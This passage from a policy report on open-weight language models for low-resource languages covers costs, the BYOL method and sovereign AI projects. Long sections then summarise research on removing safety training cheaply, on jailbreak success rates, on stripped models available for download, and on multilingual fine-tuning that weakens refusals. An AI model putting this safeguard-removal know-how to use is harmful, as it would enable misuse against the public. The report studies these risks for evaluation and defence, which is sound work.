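A clinic that asks 100 questions a day makes about 3,000 requests a month. Hosted access would cost it $1.43 at DeepSeek's price or $18 at Claude's, so it cannot save money by running its own model. A national helpline with 10,000 questions a day would just break even by running a model on its own computer at the lower price, and would save more than $1,600 a month at the higher one. Renting an H100 makes sense only at much larger volumes. One chip might not keep up at busy times with 20.7 million requests a month, which averages eight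 per second.

The table leaves out salaries. If maintaining the system takes $1,000 of staff time a month, the break-even volume rises by 2.1 million requests at DeepSeek's price and by about 167,000 at Claude's. That makes hosted access cheaper for most small organisations, so they would need another reason to run a model themselves, such as keeping patients' records in the building or working without an internet connection.

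DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model, so some of the benefit of open weights reaches people who never download anything. But a cheap general model may not be much use in Chichewa. If only the expensive hosted models handle the language well, the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, tells health ministries that most developing countries cannot own the hardware but can still have control over models. He is right about the hardware for the largest models. But a model that runs on a gaming card does not need a data centre, so the helpline's harder problem is finding a small model that works in Chichewa.

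### How BYOL teaches a model a new language

Fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English, and most everyday communication is in Chichewa and other local languages. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, short for "Bring Your Own Language", describe a method for adding such a language to an open-weight model. The team works at Microsoft and tried it on Chichewa and on Māori, from New Zealand. It has six steps:

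1. **Count the available text.** The team counts a language's words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages. Chichewa and Māori fall between 5 million and 2 billion words, which is too little to train a model from scratch but enough to extend an existing one.
2. **Choose the starting model and a translator.** Each candidate translates 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, and the team compares the results with the originals. Google's Gemma 3 did best of three open-weight models, and Microsoft's hosted Azure Translator did best of five translation systems.
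3. **Prepare the training text.** A large language model tidies up the Chichewa web pages. Azure Translator turns English educational pages into Chichewa, and the team adds some English pages so that the model keeps its English. The three parts are equal in size and total 433 million tokens for Chichewa.
4. **Continue the original training.** Gemma's base model, the version before any training as an assistant, goes through this text four times.
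5. **Fine-tune on questions and answers.** The examples are in both languages, and many are translations. The result is a Chichewa expert, but one that has become worse at many other languages.
6. **Merge the expert with Google's own assistant model.** This recovers most of what the expert lost, with no further training.

The merge is simple arithmetic on the weights. Let G be Gemma's base model, A the assistant that Google made from it, and E the Chichewa expert:

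M = G + α(A − G) + β(E − G)

Each bracket holds the changes that one round of training made to the base model, and α and β set how much of each to keep. The team used α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, which add up to one, so G cancels out and the formula reduces to M = 0.4A + 0.6E. Each weight in the merged model is an average of the corresponding weights in the assistant and the expert, with the expert counting for more. Averaging works here because A and E both started from G, so a given weight still does much the same job in each, whereas averaging two unrelated models would produce nonsense.

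The gains were large. The scores below are averages over a set of tests in each language, out of 100:

| Model | Weights | Chichewa | Māori |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| BYOL | 4 billion | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| BYOL | 12 billion | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 49.9 | 45.5 |

The smaller BYOL models did slightly better in Chichewa, and clearly better in Māori, than an ordinary Gemma nearly seven times their size. Someone with one gaming card can run these smaller models but not the larger Gemma. The 12-billion-weight BYOL model was about level with GPT-4o on 1,000 Chichewa reading questions, where another OpenAI model, used as the judge, rated the BYOL model's answers better 49% of the time.

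Most of the tests were machine translations from English. A model trained on machine-translated Chichewa may have an advantage on those tests, and native speakers might rate it less highly. The 4-billion-weight model improved from 45.4 to 53.6 on a general-knowledge test prepared by professional translators, which was less than its average gain.

The team's experiments with different training texts suggest that the method can work without a hosted translator, which helps the case for open weights. The 4-billion-weight base model scored 40.0 in Chichewa before step 4. Training on raw Chichewa web pages alone raised its score to 48.8, tidying the text and adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the Azure translations raised it to 51.8. So about three-quarters of the gain came from text that anyone can download. The fine-tuning examples in step 5 also relied on translation, so a university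 without hosted tools would still have some gaps to fill.

LoRA was a poorer substitute for full training here than in the tests by Hu and colleagues. At rank 64 it reached 43.6, less than a third of the gain from full training, and even at rank 512 it reached only 49.6. A new language apparently requires larger changes to the weights than a new task in a language the model already knows. A team that can afford only LoRA on a small rented card will probably get a weaker result. But Microsoft has published the finished models, so developers in Malawi can start from those and use LoRA for smaller jobs, such as teaching the model to answer in the style of a clinic.

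Languages with under 5 million words online need a different approach. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, the team trained a dedicated translator that turns a question into English, passes it to a strong English model and translates the answer back. This raised accuracy on the general-knowledge test by 11.5% to 14.6% compared with asking the models directly in Inuktitut. The English model can be open-weight or hosted, so published weights matter less for these languages than a good translator.

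### National and regional projects

Singapore is a rich country, but its SEA-LION models are meant for all of Southeast Asia. They belong to a S$70 million national programme that also pays for a second family of models (Tan, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, 2025). In November 2025 AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B instead of the Meta models it had used before. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the new version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text with Alibaba's technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation. The new version ranked first among open models under 200 billion weights on a test of the region's languages. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore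 latest LLM* says it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

AI Singapore uses base models from several suppliers, although headlines presented its adoption of Qwen as a switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions based on Llama, Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus as well as Qwen. A newer release is based on Qwen3.6-27B, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. The developers can reuse their data and tests when they change base models, so they can choose whichever is strongest in their languages.

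Uganda's Sunflower project has far less money behind it and covers more languages. It produced models of 14 and 32 billion weights that handle nearly all of Uganda's languages. *Sunflower* (2025) reports the best translation accuracy to date for 24 of the 31 languages tested. Volunteers who spoke several of these languages also tried the models in person. The developers concentrated on translation and acknowledge that the models still produce false information on other tasks. They think teams in other countries could repeat their process, and that many small models built by local communities would serve most of the world's languages better than one giant model.

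Many governments want something similar. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes an index that listed one government-backed sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. The ten countries that first entered the index in the first half of 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, all have low or middle incomes. The total is a better measure of ambition than of use, because two in five of the countries have only one project, some projects are not yet running, and four-fifths of the new projects concern data centres and other infrastructure.

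Most projects that produce models and disclose a base adapt foreign open weights, and about three-fifths of those bases are American. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) counts Meta's Llama in 14 of 25 such projects. Qwen is catching up. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that it appeared in one project before 2025 and then in a new one every quarter that year. By mid-2026 it was in use in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. About 40% of all model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign providers, but in Africa and Central Asia adapted open models make up nearly 80% of sovereign AI activity (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*).

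General rankings are a poor guide for a country choosing a base model. In the BYOL tests, the larger gpt-oss model, with nearly 117 billion weights, averaged 33.2 in Chichewa, below the 4-billion-weight Gemma. A team can cheaply compare models with Zamir and colleagues' translation test in step 2 before paying for any training. It would also have to check how the model handles harmful requests in the new language, since adaptation can weaken its refusals.

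### Measured benefits

A model can score well on tests without making patients, pupils or farmers better off. In February 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked which outcome indicators the government used to judge its language-model programme. The ministry replied in writing (MDDI, 2026) that the programme had built up local skills, and named the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Indonesia's GoTo Group as users, but gave no figures. The published results for Sunflower and BYOL are also limited to test scores and, in Uganda, trials with volunteers.

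The better-known measurements of AI's effects in health and schooling come from hosted models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes while they filled in the patient's record. Doctors who later reviewed records from a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they had recovered, so the study did not establish that the tool improved their health.

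De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran a randomised trial in Nigeria, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), in which secondary-school pupils used Microsoft Copilot after school under teachers' guidance. After six weeks they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who had not been invited, a large effect for such a short programme. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

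Both results support the claim that AI can help in poorer countries. They also count in favour of hosted access, because that is what the clinics and schools used. An open-weight model of similar quality might do as well, but finding out would require the same kind of trial.

The largest use of open weights is in farming, and it involves a weather model rather than a language model. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts drew on NeuralGCM, whose weights Google has published and which needs far less computing than a conventional forecasting system. The 38 million figure includes everyone who was sent a forecast, whether or not they changed their planting or harvested more because of it.

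## What it costs to remove safety training, and what removal unlocks

Removing a model's refusals can take only ten short examples, because the weights already contain the knowledge the model refuses to share. By contrast, improving a model's Chichewa took 433 million tokens of text.

### Ten examples and 20 cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading models of the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, both models answered most harmful requests. Safety training, by comparison, uses thousands or even millions of examples. The test used 330 requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. Fine-tuning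 on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by members of the same team, says that the models fine-tuned on the ten examples would also give bomb-making instructions and malware code, although the training had not covered either task. The team concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed undesirable behaviour that was already there, rather than adding any.

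*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would not fix the more basic weakness, because one of the two models Qi and colleagues altered was hosted by OpenAI. Hosted fine-tuning does have the same weakness, and inspecting customers' training examples does not fully solve it, since Qi and colleagues also succeeded with examples that moderation tools did not flag. But OpenAI could still filter the altered model's answers or shut it down, which Meta could not do with a downloaded copy of Llama-2.

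### Why refusal is easy to undo

Safety training mostly changes whether a model answers, and leaves the information in its weights intact. Suppose a pharmacy forbids its pharmacists to discuss lethal doses. It can lift the ban with one sentence, because the pharmacists still remember their pharmacology.

Refusal is also a fairly general behaviour. A few examples on some topics weaken refusals on the rest, so nobody has to undo a separate mechanism for each dangerous topic. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found a likely reason in 2024. A small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

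The rest of a model's training as an assistant also works against refusal, because it mostly rewards the model for doing what users ask and makes refusal the exception. Qi and colleagues suggest that this tension between being helpful and being harmless may be one reason even innocent fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

### Newer and larger models

Removing safety training has cost more for larger models, but not much more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed it from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a research centre at the US military academy, they used a single graphics card and cut the model's refusal rate to about 1%.

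Safety training was still easy to remove two years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples were enough to remove it within minutes. The institute itself describes safeguards on open-weight models as quick and cheap to remove. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that people have removed safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that someone has removed them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

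The article also reports a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of them, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The ordinary models were also unreliable. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Removing safety training therefore leaves almost nothing of a safeguard that was already unreliable, which is a smaller change than if ordinary models refused every request.

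These prices cover only the removal. A stripped model needs the same hardware as the original, so someone with $200 can alter a mid-sized model but cannot run Kimi K3 at home. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls this a logistics barrier, since anyone with enough processors could host a stripped model and sell access to it. The article also warns that removal may not work on the largest models and often makes them worse.

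Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one for free, without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

### The safety gap

A model that answers every dangerous question is not very useful to an attacker if the answers are wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore combine two measurements into an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capability:

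effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous knowledge × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this product after someone removes the safeguards and before. Take an invented model that gets 60% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests as released, but 95% once stripped:

- before removal: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03
- after removal: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

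The gap is 0.54, although the model has learned nothing.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy using harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects, and compliance using a separate set of harmful requests, including 283 about biological weapons. Ideally, one test would measure both by asking realistic dangerous questions and comparing the replies with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous.

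They applied this to five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the safety training hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the stripped models, after training on only 51 examples, answered up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for every original model except one 70-billion-weight version, which was more compliant from the start. For the stripped models, the product grew with size, so the safety gap was wider in larger models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

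If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give 0.52 and 0.81. These figures understate the difference in knowledge because each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, a twofold difference.

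Removing a model's safety training can also make its harmless answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two removal methods and compared models' answers to harmless trivia questions before and after. One method typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in larger models. The other had almost no effect, so an attacker can remove the safety training without making the model much worse.

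The estimate has two weaknesses. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on exam questions about related biology, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that this may exaggerate the danger. Choosing the right option out of four is also very different from making anything in a laboratory. But neither weakness affects the finding that models stay accurate after their safety training is removed, which is the best evidence here that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place.

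A small safety gap can be misleading, because it may mean only that there was little safety training to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The model refused none of them, even with its safety training intact. Its safety gap on those tasks would be close to zero, yet it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time. Because the gap measures only how much the safeguards restricted the model, the danger of a release should be judged by the capability that remains after they are removed.

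### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to what the model can already do. An attacker with more money could also train the model to be better at dangerous work. OpenAI tested for both risks before it released gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

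The gains in biology were substantial. On a test that asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it always refused. Human experts scored roughly 20%, and the altered model beat them. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, so specialist training in biology apparently contributed less.

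They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
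| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | About level with all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols not available online | Worse | Clearly better than its competitors |

The non-profit SecureBio helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

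The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

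Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but did not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it is more convincing because the company gave the extra training only to its own model. With the same training, the competing models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have stood out even less. However, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, the training sets were fairly small, and a real attacker might have built better tools around the model. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

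The cyber result in particular is out of date. Removing gpt-oss's safety training in 2025 unlocked almost nothing for a hacker, but that result does not apply to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai with 320 billion weights. In tests Anthropic published in September 2026, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of this ability.

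### Do other developers run such tests?

There is little public sign that open models are tested with their safeguards removed. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed disclosures from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no indication that any of them had done this. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of any kind for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested that model's safeguards but did not test a version with them removed.

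Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That would have been long enough to remove the safety training from a copy and test it, but the delay alone is not evidence that anyone did.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in later simulations by Anthropic, a competitor. Stokel-Walker adds that when Anthropic removed the safety restrictions altogether, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, but full compliance is consistent with the other results from models stripped of safeguards. Researchers have also begun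 to test tampering more systematically, and *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models. But outsiders usually get the weights when everyone else does, so their findings come too late to influence a release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. That is a fair excuse for not measuring how much capability fine-tuning adds, since OpenAI used its best methods to do so and may still have missed something. Developers have little excuse for not measuring how much it weakens refusals, because that test needs only 51 examples and anyone who can afford to train a large model can afford to repeat it.

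### Documented misuse

Publicly documented attacks that used stripped models are hard to find, although the models themselves are readily available. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. Its count covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how many of the plotters, if any, used a modified open-weight model.

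Criminals see a market for uncensored AI. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service on a hacking forum that could generate malware. But an uncensored service does not have to use an open-weight model with its safety training removed. Researchers found that another service, which promised cybercriminals a chatbot with no guardrails, was reselling access to Grok, a hosted model, with its safeguards bypassed (Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*).

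Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for that. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that others with similar descriptions stayed up. Some people download these models for good reasons, such as analysing an attack that a closed model refuses to discuss.

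The lack of documented attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a catastrophe would be hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence against ordinary criminal use. A model run on a private computer leaves no record with a provider, and investigators who find malware often cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But thousands of models can now be downloaded with their safeguards already removed, so skill is no longer much of an obstacle. The amount of misuse therefore depends mainly on how many people want to cause harm and whether they can run a model capable enough to help them.

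## How honest adaptation to a local language can weaken safeguards

A university that fine-tunes a model to improve its Hausa can end up with a model that is less safe than the original is in English, even if the university has no wish to remove refusals. Developers do most safety training in English, so the original model may never have learned to refuse reliably in Hausa. Fine-tuning may then weaken the refusals it did learn, even when all the training examples are harmless.

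### Refusals outside English

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, put 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted Google model, in English and four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which about 2 million people speak. Faruna also defines a score for the share of English refusals that disappears in another language:

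loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this is 1 − 35/90 = 0.61. The published score of 0.55 is the difference between 90% and 35%, and the other three scores contain the same mistake.

The size of the gap is doubtful for other reasons too. A program counted refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would usually record a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed with local stories, roles or folklore, so the test cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the framing. With only 14 requests, each one changes a rate by seven percentage points. Faruna did document a harmful answer in each of the four languages, which is good evidence that the failure happens, but the percentages are a poor measure of how often it does.

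Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, mostly avoided the problem of classifying answers by looking inside the models for the refusal mechanism that Arditi and colleagues had found. The team translated a standard set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question with local wording and settings. The measurement then had four steps:

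1. Give the model harmful and harmless questions in English, and record the list of numbers it holds at a middle layer after reading each question.
2. Average the lists for each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, r, is the English refusal direction.
3. Do the same with the questions in Hausa. Call this result d.
4. Calculate how much of r appears in d:

share retained = (d · r) ÷ (r · r)

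The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. If harmful Hausa questions changed the model's internal state exactly as harmful English ones do, the share would be 100%. A share of zero means that the two changes are unrelated, and a negative share means that they point in opposite directions. For Swahili in Llama, d · r was 4.73 and r · r was 17.32, which gives 27%. That was by far the highest result. These are the percentages for the plain translations, in models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

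| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Local wording made little difference to these shares, so the main obstacle seems to be the language rather than unfamiliar cultural references. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found one refusal direction across many languages, but argue that this finding does not hold for languages with little training text.

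A low share does not prove that a model will answer a harmful question, because the model may not have understood it. Native speakers who read the answers found frequent repetition, sudden language switches and, in Amharic, corrupted script. But Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in clear, correct Swahili. Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other African languages, consistent with its 27%. On average, the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1%, although that figure excludes refusals in unusual words.

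### Models that are safe by accident

A model that writes Hausa badly can appear safe because its garbled answers are useless to someone who wants to hurt people. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 1,000 requests in each of ten African languages, half of them harmful, with labels from native speakers. It found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because they wrote the language too poorly, not because they refused.

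Qwen2.5-7B is an extreme case. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports how it answered 500 harmful requests in Hausa. A Gemini model judged every answer safe but rated 96.2% of them low in quality. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, Qwen gave a muddled description of the shop.

This accidental protection lasts only until someone improves the model's Hausa. Successful adaptation can therefore make a model more dangerous even if it leaves the safety training untouched. This also makes it harder to interpret comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, because an increase in harmful answers may mean that refusals have weakened or only that the model can now write coherently in the language.

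### More harm and less help at once

Speakers of low-resource languages can get more harmful answers than English speakers, and more refusals of reasonable questions. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues this from a review of 207 studies, only 18 of which seriously evaluated low-resource languages. Its main figures come from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 19 languages. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to about 35% in low-resource languages, including 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. GPT-4 also followed instructions about 20 percentage points less often in low-resource languages than in English.

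That second figure counts unhelpful answers of every kind, not just wrongful refusals. As an example of a wrongful refusal, Lucas and colleagues describe a student who asks in Javanese about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965 and 1966 and gets no help, while an English speaker gets a thoughtful answer. They attribute this contrast to GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and the study they cite predates GPT-5. The example is plausible, but it does not establish how current models behave.

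A newer study, *IndicSafe* (2026), tested ten models on 6,000 prompts each across 12 South Asian languages. Of the answers, 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. Some refusals will have been correct, so 18.4% is not the rate of wrongful refusal. The models varied widely. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 49.5% of prompts, while Grok-3 gave safe answers to 84% and Claude Sonnet refused 27%. Other tests find a smaller gap between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark on which safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili.

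Both problems could have the same cause. According to Lucas and colleagues, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning pick the better of two only 49 to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. That is no better than chance, so this training cannot teach a model which Hausa requests to refuse and which to answer.

Some safety failures don't involve refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a test in which the smaller gpt-oss model gave unsafe advice in Hausa, including presenting toxic local products as safe for people. That answer would endanger an honest user more than a missing refusal would.

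### What harmless fine-tuning did to 357 models

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of harmless fine-tuning across languages. The researchers started with 1,000 ordinary English questions and answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

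The team fine-tuned six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with LoRA. Each model learned from one language at a time. The researchers repeated each run with three random starting points, for both one and three passes through the examples:

6 models × 9 languages × 3 starting points × 2 training lengths = 324

The six original models and 27 versions with gentler training brought the total to 357 models. Each received 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. Native speakers had checked the translated requests. Software translated the answers into English, and another model judged whether the answers complied with the requests.

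The table gives compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, in per cent, before and after one pass:

| Model | Fine-tuned in | Requests in English | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | as left |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | as left |
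| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | as left |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless examples more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in English but reduced Qwen's. Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests afterward, which suggests that the training had damaged it rather than made it more careful.

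The larger models, with 3 or 4 billion weights, mostly changed less, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the 4-billion-weight Gemma complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language as before. Compliance in local languages usually started low, so the model may still not have answered most of the requests. Better Portuguese is unlikely to explain all of the increase, since Portuguese has plenty of training text and Gemma officially supports it.

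Part of the damage came from the training settings. LoRA multiplies its correction to the weights by a scaling factor, which Hawkins and colleagues set at 8 to make the models adapt quickly. When they reduced it to 2, the small Gemma fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with 36.8% of English requests instead of 72.0%. But it still complied with 42.5% of Portuguese requests, up from 17.7% before fine-tuning.

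### Why English tests miss the change

After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the 4-billion-weight Gemma gave Portuguese speakers four times as many harmful answers, but tests in English would not have shown this. Fine-tuning in English hardly changed the model's compliance with harmful English requests, and fine-tuning in other languages generally lowered it. A team that tested only in English could reasonably have reported that its Portuguese model was at least as safe as the original.

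A team that tests only in the local language can also miss weakened safeguards. Llama's 3-billion-weight model became more compliant with harmful requests in English whichever language it was fine-tuned in, but its compliance in the fine-tuning language rose only for Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish. Scores on a short knowledge test had no consistent relationship with compliance, so general ability is not a reliable indicator of safety. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English changed the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests more than fine-tuning in other languages did, yet it often changed compliance least. A team therefore could not determine whether a model still refuses harmful requests by measuring how much the model has changed internally.

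Many African users also mix languages within a sentence. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites tests in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards about 40% of the time. Those prompts were attempts to defeat the safeguards, but a model for Nairobi or Kano has to handle mixed language as ordinary speech.

The Hawkins study included no African language, and its main models had at most 4 billion weights, so its results may not apply to these cities. Its closest substitute for a low-resource language was Irish. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with 1 or 2% for the other languages. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the local language tended to increase more for languages with more text online. Hausa might therefore show a smaller increase than Portuguese, perhaps because the model still writes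 it badly.

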